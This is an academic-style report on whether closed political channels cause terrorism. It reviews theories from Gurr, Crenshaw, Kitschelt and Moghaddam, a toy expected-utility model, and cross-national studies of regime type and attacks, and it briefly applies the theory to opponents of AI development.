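# Blocked Political Channels and Perceived Lack of Options as Causes of Terrorism

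## What counts as terrorism, a grievance and a closed political channel?

The blocked-channel explanation of terrorism holds that people are more likely to turn to political violence when peaceful means seem closed to them. Scholars first developed it to explain cases such as the revolutionaries of tsarist Russia, and people now apply it to artificial intelligence. AI companies usually move faster than legislatures, regulators and courts, and some people who want the technology restrained believe it could kill everyone. Someone who believes this and thinks governments will not act in time may feel that they have no lawful options left. In April 2026, someone fired into the house of an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a data center. Four days later, prosecutors say, a 20-year-old man who had warned of human extinction attacked the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

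Testing the explanation against those cases, or any others, requires fixed definitions of its terms. "Blocked" is the hardest to define because people use it for at least four different situations.

### Terrorism and grievance

Terrorism is violence, or the threat of it, by people outside government, meant to influence an audience beyond the immediate victims for a political end. The political scientist Martha Crenshaw writes in *Terrorism in Context* that terrorism "targets the few in a way that claims the attention of the many." A man who kills a judge out of private hatred commits murder but not terrorism. The killing is terrorism if he does it so that other judges, who are his audience, will stop enforcing a law he opposes.

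Plenty of scholars would draw the line elsewhere. Lucić, Bilandžić and Pandžić (2026), in *Defining Terrorism*, collected 470 definitions from academics, governments and international bodies and coded each one for 33 possible elements. Violence or force appears in 78.1 percent of them, a political aim in 70.0 percent and fear or terror in 51.5 percent. Agreement thins out quickly after that: 27.7 percent distinguish the victim from the target, and 24.0 percent mention publicity or an audience. (These figures count mentions. A definition that omits an element may still take it for granted.)

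Three disputes about the definition of terrorism matter here. The first is whether states can commit it. Lucić and colleagues think they can, but the blocked-channel explanation concerns people who lack the power to change policy, so it doesn't cover state violence. The second is whether terrorism requires a group. Neither Lucić and colleagues nor the definition above requires one, but much of the older theory, including Crenshaw's, concerns organizations and may fit lone attackers badly. The third is whether the victims must be incidental. Lucić and colleagues point out that the assassins of Tsar Alexander II and President McKinley killed their intended targets. This is a good objection to definitions that require incidental victims, but a weaker one to definitions that require only some further audience, since the killer of a head of state nearly always has one.

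Researchers who count attacks need a rule that a coder can apply to a news report. The University of Maryland's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) sets out the rule used for a database of more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. Every incident must be intentional, involve violence or an immediate threat of it, and be carried out by someone other than a state. It must also meet two of three further tests: a political, economic, religious or social goal; an intention to coerce, intimidate or send a message to a larger audience than the victims; and a setting outside legitimate warfare. Violence against property counts, so arson in an empty building can enter the database. An attack counts only if the attackers were at least on their way to it, so the database omits plots that police break up at the planning stage. A country with very good police may therefore record fewer attacks than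 its politics would suggest.

A grievance is a wrong that a person or group believes it suffers or foresees, whether or not the belief is correct. The definition includes beliefs because the people who act on grievances are often not the ones who suffer most. Crenshaw (1981), in *The Causes of Terrorism*, observed that terrorists in West Germany, Japan and Italy came from privileged backgrounds. Newman (2006), in *Exploring the “Root Causes” of Terrorism*, adds that people respond to social conditions as they perceive them, whatever their own circumstances. The definition also includes foreseen wrongs because it would otherwise exclude someone whose only complaint is about a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

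Newman also reports that some commentators dislike any discussion of causes because they fear it lends terrorists legitimacy. But investigating what led to an attack doesn't require accepting that it was legitimate, and violence can be indefensible even when the grievance behind it is entirely accurate.

### Access, responsiveness and the city protests of 1968

Political access is the ability to present demands to decision-makers, whether by voting, lobbying, going to court, answering a consultation or protesting lawfully. Responsiveness is how far decision-makers change policy because of those demands. A group can have plenty of access and still get almost no change in policy. For *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities*, Eisinger (1972) and his assistants read newspapers from 43 cities and found 120 protests against local government between May and October 1968. Officials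 met or spoke with the protesters in 58 percent of cases and made concessions in 15 percent.

Eisinger's main purpose was to find out what sort of city had protests. How people behave in politics, he argued, depends partly on their own resources and partly on "the openings, weak spots, barriers, and resources of the political system itself." He called these features the structure of political opportunities. A political opportunity structure, in the wording that suits most later work, is the set of features of a political system that make it easier or harder for outsiders to be heard and to win change. Eisinger published the study as a journal article in 1973, and Meyer and Minkoff (2004), in *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, call it the first explicit use of a political opportunity framework. (They also describe it as a study of riots, which is a slip. Eisinger left riots out on purpose.)

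He compared two hypotheses. Under the linear model, people protest out of frustration when they lack access to the political system, so the most closed cities should have the most protest. Under the curvilinear model, protest peaks in cities between the two extremes, where people can see that the system sometimes responds but lose patience with how slowly it does so. There is less protest in very closed cities because the authorities suppress it or people think it futile, and less in very open ones because people don't need it.

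The curvilinear model fit the evidence better. Eisinger treated cities with an elected mayor as more open than those run by a hired manager, because a mayor has to please voters. Three or more protests took place in 11 of the 17 mayoral cities and 8 of the 26 manager cities. Protest by black residents was also more common where their share of council seats came closer to their share of the population. Both results are the opposite of what the linear model predicts. But protest was also more common in cities with a smaller managerial and business-owning class, which Eisinger took as a sign that few people held the resources needed for power, and in cities with high crime, which he read as a sign of impotent government. He concluded that protest flourished in cities that had both openings and barriers.

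This evidence is only suggestive. Together, the three features of local government that Eisinger measured explained 17 percent of the variation in protest, and city size had a stronger correlation with protest (0.46) than mayoral government did (0.35). His data covered a single summer, so they could not show a city opening up, and he used the mixture of features as a stand-in for data over time. Counting a high crime rate as a "closed" feature of politics also seems hard to justify. *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997* (Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone, 2003) reports a broader criticism, that the theory is ad hoc, lacks clear measurement and fails to separate opportunities from other conditions that contribute to protest. The theory would fit any result if researchers could decide after the event which features were openings and which were barriers.

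Another reason not to apply the curve directly to terrorism is that Eisinger excluded shootings, assaults, looting and threats of violence from his data, and all but seven of the 120 protests were peaceful. He thought protest and violence worked so differently that they probably arose under different conditions. Protesters limit their risks and leave any threat unspoken, while people who choose violence risk death, prison and the loss of whatever legitimacy they had. Earlier studies that he cited had found no link between riots and the local opportunity structure, but *The Conditions of Racial Violence in American Cities* (1978) later proposed a curve for riots, along with a separate effect of closed institutions. The question was therefore unsettled even for riots. Riots are also mass events and often spontaneous, so they are a poor model for an attack that one person or a small cell plans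 in secret.

### Four meanings of "blocked"

A closed channel is a lawful route to change that the authorities bar or that has almost no chance of working. Crenshaw uses "blocked" in both senses, for regimes that block the legal expression of opposition and, borrowing from Luigi Bonanate, for a "blocked society" that is stable but resists innovation. People also use the word more loosely when they complain about lost votes and bought officials. For clarity, this report calls these four uses exclusion, deadlock, defeat and capture. These categories are not a standard typology, and real cases often mix them.

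Suppose that some residents of a town want a local law to cap the noise and water use of data centers.

Under exclusion, the residents cannot put their demand to anyone with the power to grant it. The council hears no public comment on land use, the town has no procedure for a ballot measure, and the police refuse every application to march. Because the residents have no access, the question of whether officials are responsive does not arise.

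In a deadlock, by contrast, the council hears the residents and a majority agrees with them. But the law also needs the mayor's signature and a county board's consent, and the council, mayor and board each want a version that the others reject. Political scientists call such people and bodies veto players, because policy cannot change until each of them agrees. Nobody has shut the residents out, and their opponents may be just as stuck, since a law to loosen the existing rules would need the same three approvals. More hearings would not help either side, because the obstacle is the number of consents a law needs.

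Now suppose that the proposal goes to a fair vote after a full debate, and 58 percent of the town votes no. This is defeat rather than closure. The channel was open and worked, and the residents lost because most of their neighbors disagreed with them. If this counted as closure, so would the fair defeat of every unpopular cause. A group that will foreseeably lose every fair vote for decades is a harder case, because it has almost no practical chance of success by voting. Unlike an excluded group, it can still try to change minds, but how much comfort it takes from that will depend on how long it thinks it has.

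Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or legislature serves the industry it should oversee. Residents may still have access to the process, but their access counts for less than the industry's. Suppose each resident gets three minutes to speak to the town council about a proposed data center law. The data center company's lawyers have spent months drafting the text with the council's staff, and the town's independent noise expert hopes for a job with the company. The council then passes a law with exemptions that cover every data center in the town.

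Residents can lose a council vote because a company has captured the council or because they were fairly outvoted, and the vote itself can look the same. To tell the two apart, an observer has to know how the council reached its decision. Both sides have an interest in obscuring this, since the residents would rather believe they were cheated and the company would rather appear to have won by argument. Perceived closure is the belief that lawful routes are closed, which may be more or less accurate. Residents who lost fairly may be as sure that the system is rigged as residents who faced a captured council. If perceived closure is what moves people toward violence, a researcher who measures only the actual rules will miss part of the cause. If actual closure matters more, a survey of how people feel will mislead.

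### Necessary conditions, sufficient conditions and risk

"Blocked channels cause terrorism" could mean three things. It could mean that closure is necessary, so terrorism never happens without it. One attack by someone who had good lawful options would refute that claim. It could also mean that closure is sufficient, so terrorism always follows from it. One shut-out group that stays peaceful would refute that. Or it could mean that closure makes terrorism more likely. No single case can refute this last claim, so testing it requires comparing rates of terrorism between people or places that face closure and similar ones that do not.

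The two stronger claims are easy to refute. Crenshaw notes that a dissatisfied group is neither a necessary nor a sufficient cause of terrorism, since most people who suffer discrimination never turn to terrorism and some terrorists have suffered none. Newman similarly notes that millions of people live with poverty, exclusion and denial of rights, but the vast majority do not become terrorists, and most societies with these conditions do not produce terrorism.

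Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people in a country believe politics is closed to them and ten of them carry out attacks, while 25 of the ten million people who don't believe this do so. The rates are 10 per million and 2.5 per million, so people who hold the belief are four times as likely to carry out an attack, which would be a large effect by the standards of social science. Yet 99.999 percent of them attack nobody, and 25 of the 35 attackers don't hold the belief. A police force that watched everyone who holds it would be watching a million people to find ten attackers, and would miss the other 25.

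The belief cannot explain why those ten acted, because the other 999,990 shared it. The National Research Council's *Origins and Contexts of Terrorism* (2002) rejects the search for a single cause and sorts the factors into remote background conditions, circumstances that make terrorism easier, events that set it off and influences that hold it back. It also separates two levels of explanation: the historical, social and political conditions in which terrorism can take root, and the immediate motives, ideology and group life of those who commit it. A widely shared belief that political channels are closed belongs to the first level. It might explain why one decade or one country has more attacks than another, but it is little help in predicting which person will commit them.

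The same arithmetic limits what researchers can learn from attackers alone. Suppose all ten had left letters complaining that politics was closed. The letters would be good evidence of what the attackers believed, or wanted others to think they believed. But to tell whether the belief raised the risk of an attack, researchers would also need to know how many people who hold it never attack anyone, and how often people who don't hold it carry out attacks.

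## Why would a closed channel turn a grievance into violence?

Most people who think politics is closed to them never attack anyone, so defenders of the blocked-channel explanation have to explain how closure occasionally leads a person with a grievance to violence. Social scientists have proposed several mechanisms since 1970, and they disagree mainly about whether closure works by making people angry or by changing which methods they expect to succeed. An angry person might attack with no prospect of success, while a calculating one would attack only if they thought violence had better prospects than the alternatives.

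### Relative deprivation

The political scientist Ted Robert Gurr developed the best-known theory that explains political violence through anger. In *Why Men Rebel* (1970), he defined relative deprivation as the gap between what people believe they are entitled to and what they think they can get or keep, including a say in political decisions as well as money and security. In Gurr's account, this gap produces discontent, which becomes political when people blame the government for it. Whether it becomes violent depends on how justified and useful people think violence is, and on how strong the dissidents are compared with the regime.

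A closed channel could contribute at each stage. A group that loses its lawful routes still expects as much as before but has fewer ways to get it. It also knows whom to blame and has less reason to think anything short of violence is useful.

The gap between what people expect and what they have can widen even as their lives improve. Walker and Smith's *Fifty Years of Relative Deprivation Research* gives the example of American urban riots that followed a period of economic and political gains for minorities, whose expectations had risen faster than their conditions. The encyclopedia entry *Relative Deprivation* explains that Gurr's later work compares people's actual welfare with what they feel entitled to, so by his account even a privileged group may rebel over a perceived disadvantage.

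Relative deprivation has the same weakness as political opportunity theory, because a researcher can find some unmet expectation among the rioters after almost any riot. Walker and Smith note how tempting the idea is as an explanation after the fact. They also complain that research on it has progressed "only fitfully" since Samuel Stouffer and colleagues introduced it in 1949 to explain puzzling patterns of satisfaction among soldiers.

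Gurr later moved away from the term and, as he reports forty years on in *Why Men Rebel Redux*, wrote of grievances and a sense of injustice instead. *Unfairness and Radicalization* (Van den Bos, 2019) likewise organizes its review of the psychological research around perceived unfairness. This emphasis matters for closed channels because residents can end up with the same noisy data center whether they lose fairly or the council is captured. If injustice is what moves people, capture should be the more dangerous of the two. An attitude study that Crenshaw quotes gives some support to this idea. It found that ideas of fairness may have more to do with attitudes toward violence than feelings of deprivation do, though such attitudes are far from violence itself.

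### Crenshaw's two routes

While Gurr wanted to explain political violence in general, including riots and civil wars, Crenshaw focused on terrorism, which she treated as the deliberate choice of an organization. She distinguished preconditions, which are long-term background conditions, from precipitants, the events that come immediately before a campaign. Some preconditions only make terrorism possible. These include large cities, modern transport, a tradition that justifies violence, and police who cannot or will not stop conspirators. Other preconditions give people a reason for terrorism, and she described two separate ways they do this.

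Martha Crenshaw's "The Causes of Terrorism" (1981) describes two routes to terrorism. In the first, an identifiable part of the population, such as an ethnic minority, suffers discrimination and forms a movement to win equal rights or a separate state. An extremist faction of the movement then turns to terrorism. In the second, a regime bars people from taking part in politics and persecutes dissenters. The people who turn to terrorism are often young, educated and middle-class, and the wider population may be apathetic. Crenshaw's example of the second route is Tsarist Russia in the 1870s. The regime had closed off legal opposition but was too inefficient to crush illegal opposition, so revolutionaries had both a motive and an opportunity.

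For the Russian revolutionaries, political closure was itself the grievance, whereas an ethnic minority's grievance is discrimination, and closure might at most help an extremist faction win the argument against its moderates. Many later writers conflate these two routes. *Kinder, Gentler, Safer?* (Bogaards 2018) finds this in the work of the political scientists Matt Qvortrup and Arend Lijphart, who argue that a grievance leads to terrorism only when the political system gives it no outlet. This is what most people mean by blocked channels, and it is a stronger claim than Crenshaw's.

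The events that Crenshaw says precipitate terrorism also fit the popular version imperfectly. The usual trigger, she says, is a government's unexpected use of force. Britain executed the leaders of the Easter Rising before Michael Collins began his campaign in Ireland, and West German police killed a demonstrator, Benno Ohnesorg, before the Red Army Faction emerged. She does not list lost votes or stalled bills. She does say that the dramatic failure of other methods can push a group toward terrorism, but the failed method in her example is conventional war. After Israel defeated the Arab states in 1967, Palestinian militants stopped relying on them.

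She also qualified the claim that terrorists have no other choice. A group may be weak because the regime suppresses it, or because hardly anyone agrees with it. In her view it is "wrong to assume that where there is terrorism there is oppression." Most of the groups active in Western Europe and Japan in the 1970s could have used lawful methods but rejected them because they distrusted the regime, had no interest in winning a majority or were impatient. Impatience makes an open channel harder to distinguish from a closed one, because a lawful campaign that needs ten years is useless to someone who thinks there are only two years left, even if it would probably succeed.

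### Confrontation and revolution

If closure pushes people out of lawful politics, movements with the same aim should behave differently in open and closed countries. *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt, 1986) compares opponents of nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. These cases compare well because the technology was the same and so, at the start, were the alliances of companies and officials behind it. Kitschelt assessed how open each political system was to new demands and, separately, how well each government could carry out its policies. In Sweden and the United States, the more open systems, activists relied largely on lobbying, public hearings, lawsuits and, in Sweden, a referendum. In the more closed systems of France and West Germany, activists leaned toward mass demonstrations and site occupations, some of which led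 to clashes with police. American activists also occupied the construction site at Seabrook in New Hampshire, so the split was not perfect.

West Germany and France both depended heavily on imported energy, at 58 and 75 percent, but their debates over nuclear power went differently. This counts against the explanation that countries short of energy pushed harder for nuclear power and so provoked more resistance. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* attributes the impact of these debates partly to the channels through which critics could influence policy. Kitschelt also considered whether governments protected nuclear power more where they had no strong domestic energy companies. That fits France and the United States but not West Germany and Sweden, which had weak energy industries and still retreated from nuclear power.

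He added that student movements in the late 1960s had also been more militant in France and West Germany than in Sweden or the United States. This is weak additional evidence because anti-nuclear groups recruited some of their members from those same movements, and the later activists may have kept their old habits. Four countries are also too few to distinguish a general effect of closure from the particular histories of French and German protest.

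Opponents of nuclear power could sue in both the United States and West Germany. According to Kitschelt, however, no appeals court in either country had permanently revoked a nuclear license, the ruling plaintiffs most wanted. American opponents still stayed mostly within lawful politics. Perhaps being heard was enough to keep them there, or perhaps lawsuits were worthwhile because they delayed construction.

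Confrontation in Kitschelt's study mostly means demonstrations and occupations, which are very far from terrorism. The better-known argument about organized violence concerns revolutions. In *No Other Way Out*, Goodwin (2001) compared revolutionary movements in Southeast Asia, Central America and Eastern Europe during the Cold War. He concluded that poverty and inequality only partly explained these movements, which responded more directly to "political oppression and violence, typically brutal and indiscriminate." According to the publisher's description, revolution became the "only way out" for people who opposed certain intransigent regimes. The regimes most at risk were authoritarian and excluded organized opponents, but lacked the reach to police all their territory.

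One of the main strengths of Goodwin's book is that it includes a country where no strong revolutionary movement appeared. Many earlier scholars had compared successful revolutions only with one another, which cannot show whether their supposed causes are also present in peaceful countries. Living conditions in Honduras were as bad as in neighboring Nicaragua, El Salvador and Guatemala, but Goodwin thought its politics were different, because Honduran governments gave unions and peasant groups more room to operate and killed far fewer of their members.

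But this conclusion doesn't apply directly to terrorism, because a revolutionary movement needs a large following and terrorists typically lack one. Crenshaw suggests that terrorism is most likely where a small elite is angry and everyone else is passive. The closure that Goodwin describes is also extreme. Someone who joins guerrillas because soldiers are killing union organizers is in a very different situation from someone whose bill failed in committee.

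### Perceived opportunity

Kitschelt and Goodwin both start from the actual features of states. The sociologist Charles Kurzman asked whether people's beliefs about those features might matter more. He studied the Iranian revolution of 1979 in his article *Structural Opportunity and Perceived Opportunity in Social-Movement Theory* (1996) and a later book. Kurzman notes on his web page that the CIA forecast stability a hundred days before the monarchy fell, and that even many of the revolutionaries were pessimistic. Few people responded when Ayatollah Khomeini called for rebellion in 1977. About a year later the crowds became enormous, which Kurzman explains by saying that Iranians had begun to think the movement could win. "Only then did a lot of people begin to consider the monarchy illegitimate," he told Endeavors, his university's research magazine.

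This reverses the order of events in Gurr's theory, where people feel an injustice first and then consider what to do about it. Kurzman (2004) argues in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?* that people in a revolution act largely on their best guesses about what others will do, and that these guesses can change quickly and unpredictably. The Iranian evidence therefore links mobilization to hope. The blocked-channel explanation requires people to despair of lawful methods and also have some hope of violent ones. The comparison is limited, however, because a demonstrator is safer and more effective in a crowd of a million than in a crowd of a hundred, while a lone attacker doesn't need anyone else to turn up.

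People also mobilize without any sign of a political opening. *Are Protestors Opportunists?* codes the American AIDS activists of ACT UP in its case table as having none of four kinds of political opportunity, and notes that an anti-gay Supreme Court decision triggered their activism. They responded to the closed channel with furious and often disruptive protest, but not with terrorism.

The psychologist Fathali Moghaddam treats perceived closure as an early step in a longer path to violence. In his "staircase to terrorism," published in 2005, he describes a building where each floor holds fewer people than the one below. The ground floor holds everyone who feels unjustly treated. On the first floor, people look for ways to improve their situation, and those who find one, or who believe that decision-makers hear them fairly, go no higher. Those who reach the second floor direct their anger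 at someone they blame. On the third, they come to see terrorism as morally justified. On the fourth, they join a terrorist group, and on the fifth, they overcome their inhibitions and attack.

Closed channels matter most on the model's first floor. *Terrorisme* (Lygre, 2009), a Norwegian thesis on the model, quotes a similar idea from Ingrid Betancourt, a politician whom Colombian guerrillas held hostage for six years. She thought terrorists start from the belief that nobody hears them, and that getting them to talk undermines their reasoning.

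The staircase shows how a common belief can help cause something very rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people start on the ground floor and one in ten of the people on each floor climbs to the next. After five flights, ten people reach the top. If a closed channel doubles the share who climb from the first floor to the second and changes nothing else, the number of attackers doubles to twenty.

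The fixed order of the floors is harder to defend, since a lone attacker skips the fourth floor. Crenshaw also warns that people may adopt an attitude after they act, to rationalize what they did. Someone might join a violent group because a friend belongs to it, and learn only later to say that politics was closed.

### Lawful action, violence or giving up

When lawful politics fails, most people give up on politics rather than turn to terrorism. Any account of the choice has to include this third option, but theories that treat terrorism as a calculated choice often assume only two. Qvortrup and Lijphart, as Bogaards quotes them, describe people comparing the expected utilities of "engaging in domestic terrorism or in electoral politics."

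A simple model can compare giving up, lawful action and violence. In this model, each action raises the chance of political success by some amount. Its expected value to a person is that increase multiplied by what success is worth to them (the stake), minus what they lose by acting. Giving up has a value of 0. The loss is 2 for lawful action, which takes time and money, and 50 for violence, which can lead to prison, injury or death. All the numbers are invented, and the chances are the person's own estimates.

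| Stake | Effect of lawful action on chance of success | Effect of violence | Value of lawful action | Value of violence | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +10% | +0.5% | 8 | −49.5 | Lawful action |
| 100 | +1% | +0.5% | −1 | −49.5 | Giving up |
| 100,000 | +1% | +0.5% | 998 | 450 | Lawful action |
| 100,000 | +0.4% | +0.5% | 398 | 450 | Violence |
| 100,000 | +1% | −0.2% | 998 | −250 | Lawful action |

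The person starts with a 10 percent chance of winning by lawful means, so campaigning is worthwhile. Then a defeat cuts the chance to 1 percent. Campaigning now costs more than it is worth, but violence is still far worse than either alternative, and the person gives up. At this stake, closing the lawful channel completely would not change the result. (Whether real people give up after a failure is a question that psychologists have studied in experiments.)

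With a stake of 100,000, giving up is no longer attractive, because even a 1 percent chance of success is worth a great deal. But lawful action is still more than twice as valuable as violence. High stakes give a person a reason to keep trying, and it makes the most sense to use whichever method seems most likely to work.

Violence has the higher value in the fourth row, where the chance of success by lawful means has dropped to 0.4 percent. The blocked-channel explanation is most plausible here, because nothing about violence has changed. It requires a very large stake, a nearly worthless lawful route and a belief that violence helps. If the person instead believes that an attack would discredit the cause, as in the last row, violence has a negative value, and a higher stake makes it more negative. Someone who thinks the survival of humanity is at stake would then have more reason than anyone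 to avoid violence.

In the model, when the stake is 100,000, a person prefers violence to lawful action once they think its chance of success is about 0.05 percentage points higher. Nobody can estimate the effect of a political act that precisely, so the choice depends on a guess, and people who are angry or isolated may guess badly. According to Crenshaw, the Russian revolutionaries of Narodnaya Volya (People's Will), who killed Alexander II in 1881, had no detailed idea of how his death would force his successor to liberalize.

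In practice, the options also overlap more than the table suggests. Bogaards points out that many political parties have links to terrorist groups, and that some terrorists are "bad losers" who took up arms after failing to win enough votes. If a group campaigns and attacks at the same time, the attacks may ruin its campaign.

### Revenge, status and loyalty

The model assumes that people want political success and treat violence as a way to get it. It counts moral objections only as a reason against violence that a large enough stake could outweigh. But most people would refuse to kill for a political cause, however large the stake.

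Other motives push the opposite way, and they may have little to do with closed channels. Crenshaw thinks that if terrorists share a single emotion, it is the desire to avenge their comrades or the people they hope to represent. The French anarchist Ravachol acted in the 1890s to avenge two anarchists whom police had beaten and a court had imprisoned. After the state executed him, others attacked to avenge him. Someone who wants revenge gets it as soon as the victim is hurt, even with no chance of changing policy. If revenge were worth 60 to the person in the table, violence would be the best option even in the first row, where lawful action was working well.

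If the model adds a number for revenge, another for status and another for excitement, it will fit every case but explain nothing, because any attack could be put down to a large enough number for some motive. The motives are real, though. Boris Savinkov, who led a Russian terrorist organization in the early twentieth century, suspected one recruit of wanting adventure and tried to discourage him by telling him how dull the work was. Crenshaw suggests that the prospect of being avenged can give a terrorist's death meaning and even fame. Bogaards notes a distinction between groups that use terrorism for an outside goal and groups for which the violence is a form of expression, such as West Germany's Baader-Meinhof Gang (another name for the Red Army Faction). An offer of political access should appeal only to groups with an outside goal.

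Loyalty to the group can matter more over time. Members of an underground organization can trust only one another, and they share danger and guilt. Leaving means losing nearly everyone they know. Crenshaw therefore doubts that reopening a channel would stop a campaign already under way. She writes that terrorism may continue until the group is physically destroyed, even if the government satisfies the original grievance or offers another way to express opposition.

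## Do countries that shut people out of politics have more terrorism?

If closed ​political channels make terrorism more likely, countries that keep people out of politics should have more of it. Scholars have compared attacks in democracies and dictatorships since the early 1980s, and their results conflict. One reason is that democracy could both reduce and increase terrorism. It gives people peaceful ways to press their demands, so fewer of them should think that only violence will work. But it also protects free association, free movement and the rights of suspects, which makes attacks easier to organize, and a free press gives attackers publicity.

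The political scientist Joe Eyerman called these the political access argument and the strategic argument. They lead to opposite predictions about the number of attacks, but both could describe real causes. A dictatorship might have no terrorism because its citizens are content, or because its secret police stop angry citizens from carrying out attacks.

### Early counts of attacks

William Eubank and Leonard Weinberg reported in 1994 that terrorism and democracy were associated. Critics objected that they should have counted attacks instead of terrorist groups, so *Terrorism and Democracy* (Eubank and Weinberg 2001) used a database of international attacks from 1980 to 1987. It sorted 159 governments into five types and counted attacks by the attacker's home country. The last column below divides those counts by the number of countries of each type.

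| Type of government | Countries | Attacks by their citizens | Attacks per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable democracy | 28 | 402 | 14.4 |
| Insecure democracy | 26 | 199 | 7.7 |
| Partial democracy | 18 | 332 | 18.4 |
| Limited authoritarian regime | 48 | 227 | 4.7 |
| Absolutist regime | 39 | 167 | 4.3 |

Eubank and Weinberg concluded that terrorism was most common in stable democracies, whether they looked at where attacks happened, who carried them out or who the victims were. The totals do show this, but partial democracies produced more attackers per country than stable ones. The database they used also covers only attacks with some international element, so it is a poor guide to people who attack targets at home because they are shut out of politics.

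A single label for each country cannot separate political access from the freedoms that help attackers. Li (2005), in *Does Democracy Promote or Reduce Transnational Terrorist Incidents?*, measured different parts of democracy separately in about 119 countries from 1975 to 1997. Transnational attacks, meaning attacks that involve more than one country, were less common where more people took part in democratic politics and more common where the government faced tighter constraints. This pattern fits both the argument that access reduces terrorism and the argument that freedoms help attackers. It supports the blocked-channel explanation better than any simple count does, but only for transnational terrorism.

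### A model with both effects

Gaibulloev, Piazza and Sandler (2017), in *Regime Types and Terrorism*, put the two arguments into one mathematical model and added a third effect. A terrorist group chooses a number of attacks, *a*. At the same time, a government chooses how much effort, *e*, to put into stopping them. The level of democracy, δ, runs from 0 for a strict autocracy to 1 for the most democratic regime possible. The group tries to make the following as large as it can:

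u(a; δ) − c(a, e; δ)

Here *u* is the group's gain from its attacks (*a*) and *c* is their cost to the group. The group adds attacks until the gain from one more equals its cost, or ∂u/∂a = ∂c/∂a. More democracy (δ) lowers the gain from one more attack (∂²u/∂a∂δ < 0), because people who already have a voice in politics gain less from violence. It also lowers the cost of one more attack (∂²c/∂a∂δ < 0), because the police face more legal limits. If the government's effort stays the same, more democracy leads to more attacks when it lowers this cost by more than the gain, and to fewer when it lowers the gain by more.

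The government, meanwhile, tries to make this as small as it can:

δ × l(e, a) + C(e)

In the model, *l* is the losses from terrorism and *C* is the cost of fighting it. The losses get more weight when δ is higher, because the model assumes that democratic governments care more about their citizens' lives and property. A more democratic government therefore puts more effort into fighting any given number of attacks, which raises the group's costs.

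Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group in a strict autocracy would gain 10 from an attack but lose 14, because the police would probably catch its members, so it doesn't attack. The regime then relaxes its policing but gives people little real say in politics. The gain falls only to 9 while the cost falls to 6, and the group attacks. In a full democracy, the gain falls to 3. The cost stays at 6 because better protection offsets the effect of greater freedom, so the group doesn't attack. Terrorism therefore peaks in the middle, and a graph of attacks by level of democracy looks like an upside-down U.

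The equations also allow other shapes, depending on the numbers used. The curve appears only if repression matters most at the autocratic end and access and protection matter most at the democratic end. Gaibulloev and colleagues argue for this with examples, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics. They also treat dictators oddly. When δ is 0, the government gives no weight to losses from terrorism and would spend nothing on preventing it, whereas real dictatorships often spend heavily on secret police. The model includes that repression in the group's costs instead.

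### How large is the inverted U?

Gaibulloev and colleagues tested the model on data from 159 countries from 1970 to 2012, mostly grouped into five-year periods. They measured democracy mainly with the Polity score, which runs from −10 for a complete autocracy to +10 for a complete democracy. Countries scoring between −5 and 5 count as anocracies, which mix democratic and autocratic features.

A few countries have a great many attacks and many have none, so the researchers mainly used negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary this much. They ran it with and without country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself in other periods to remove the influence of its unchanging characteristics. They also tried Poisson models, models that handle large numbers of zeros separately, and an instrumental variable. The instrumental variable was regime change in the surrounding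 region, which they used to predict a country's own regime so that the country's own terrorism was less likely to explain the result.

In a straight-line fit, more democracy went with more domestic terrorism, as in much of the earlier research. Adding country and time effects made this relationship statistically insignificant, which suggests that the older finding had more to do with which countries happened to be democracies than with what democracy does. The curved relationship remained significant with the same effects added. For transnational attacks, the curve peaked at about 0.6 on a democracy scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to a Polity score of about +2.

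Among anocracies, regimes that mix democracy and autocracy, the more democratic ones (scoring between 0 and 5) had an average of 13.6 domestic attacks a year, over twice the 6.4 for those scoring between −5 and 0. These are raw averages, which don't adjust for population, wealth or war.

The drop in attacks is much larger on the autocratic side of the curve than on the democratic side. In one version of the analysis, with controls but without country effects, the coefficients imply that autocracies had about 77 percent fewer domestic attacks than anocracies. Democracies had about 21 percent fewer, but that difference could not be distinguished from zero. With country and time effects, the figures were 62 and 22 percent, and the evidence for the democratic side was still weak. The regimes that shut people out most thoroughly had the least recorded terrorism. If political access reduces domestic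 terrorism, it lowers these totals much less than whatever keeps them down in autocracies.

The argument that political exclusion leads to terrorism has more support when studies measure participation separately from constraints on the executive. In models with country effects, Gaibulloev and colleagues found that higher participation was associated with less domestic terrorism, while tighter constraints were mostly associated with more. This extends Li's pattern to domestic attacks, although many of their other estimates for participation and constraints were not statistically significant.

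The curve could be an artifact of the Polity score, which may itself reflect political violence and so place violent countries in the middle of the scale. When Gaibulloev and colleagues removed the two suspect components, the curve mostly remained, though not for one measure of transnational attacks when they included country fixed effects. A more basic limit is that the Polity scores of 29 countries, including most Western ones, never changed during the study, so estimates with country fixed effects can reveal little about what happens when a settled democracy becomes somewhat less open.

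### When regimes become more closed

Another way to test the explanation is to follow countries as they become less democratic. *The Ambivalent Effect of Autocratization on Domestic Terrorism* (Lott, Croissant and Trinn, 2023) used data on 182 countries from 1970 to 2020 to compare changes in terrorism between countries that became less democratic and countries that did not. Democracies that began to backslide had about 20 fewer attacks three to five years later. When existing autocracies became more autocratic, attacks rose by about 10 to 14 up to two years afterward.

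The second result is good evidence for the blocked-channel explanation, but it fits poorly with the inverted U, which predicts less terrorism as an autocracy becomes stricter. The fall in terrorism in backsliding democracies could still fit the curve. The inverted U predicts more terrorism when a full democracy slides toward the middle, but Lott and colleagues note that backsliding mainly affects newer and weaker democracies. Many of these may start near the peak, so further closure would move them down the autocratic side, where terrorism is lower. The sample includes only 32 episodes that began in democracies, so a few unusual countries could strongly affect the result.

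Terrorism can also lead governments to shut people out of politics. In *Terrorism, Civil Liberties, and Political Rights*, a study of 48 democracies from 1971 to 2007, Hunter (2016) found that attacks weakened both civil liberties and political rights. A country might therefore have closed politics and a lot of terrorism because its government cracked down after attacks, and comparing countries in a single year would not reveal whether this had happened.

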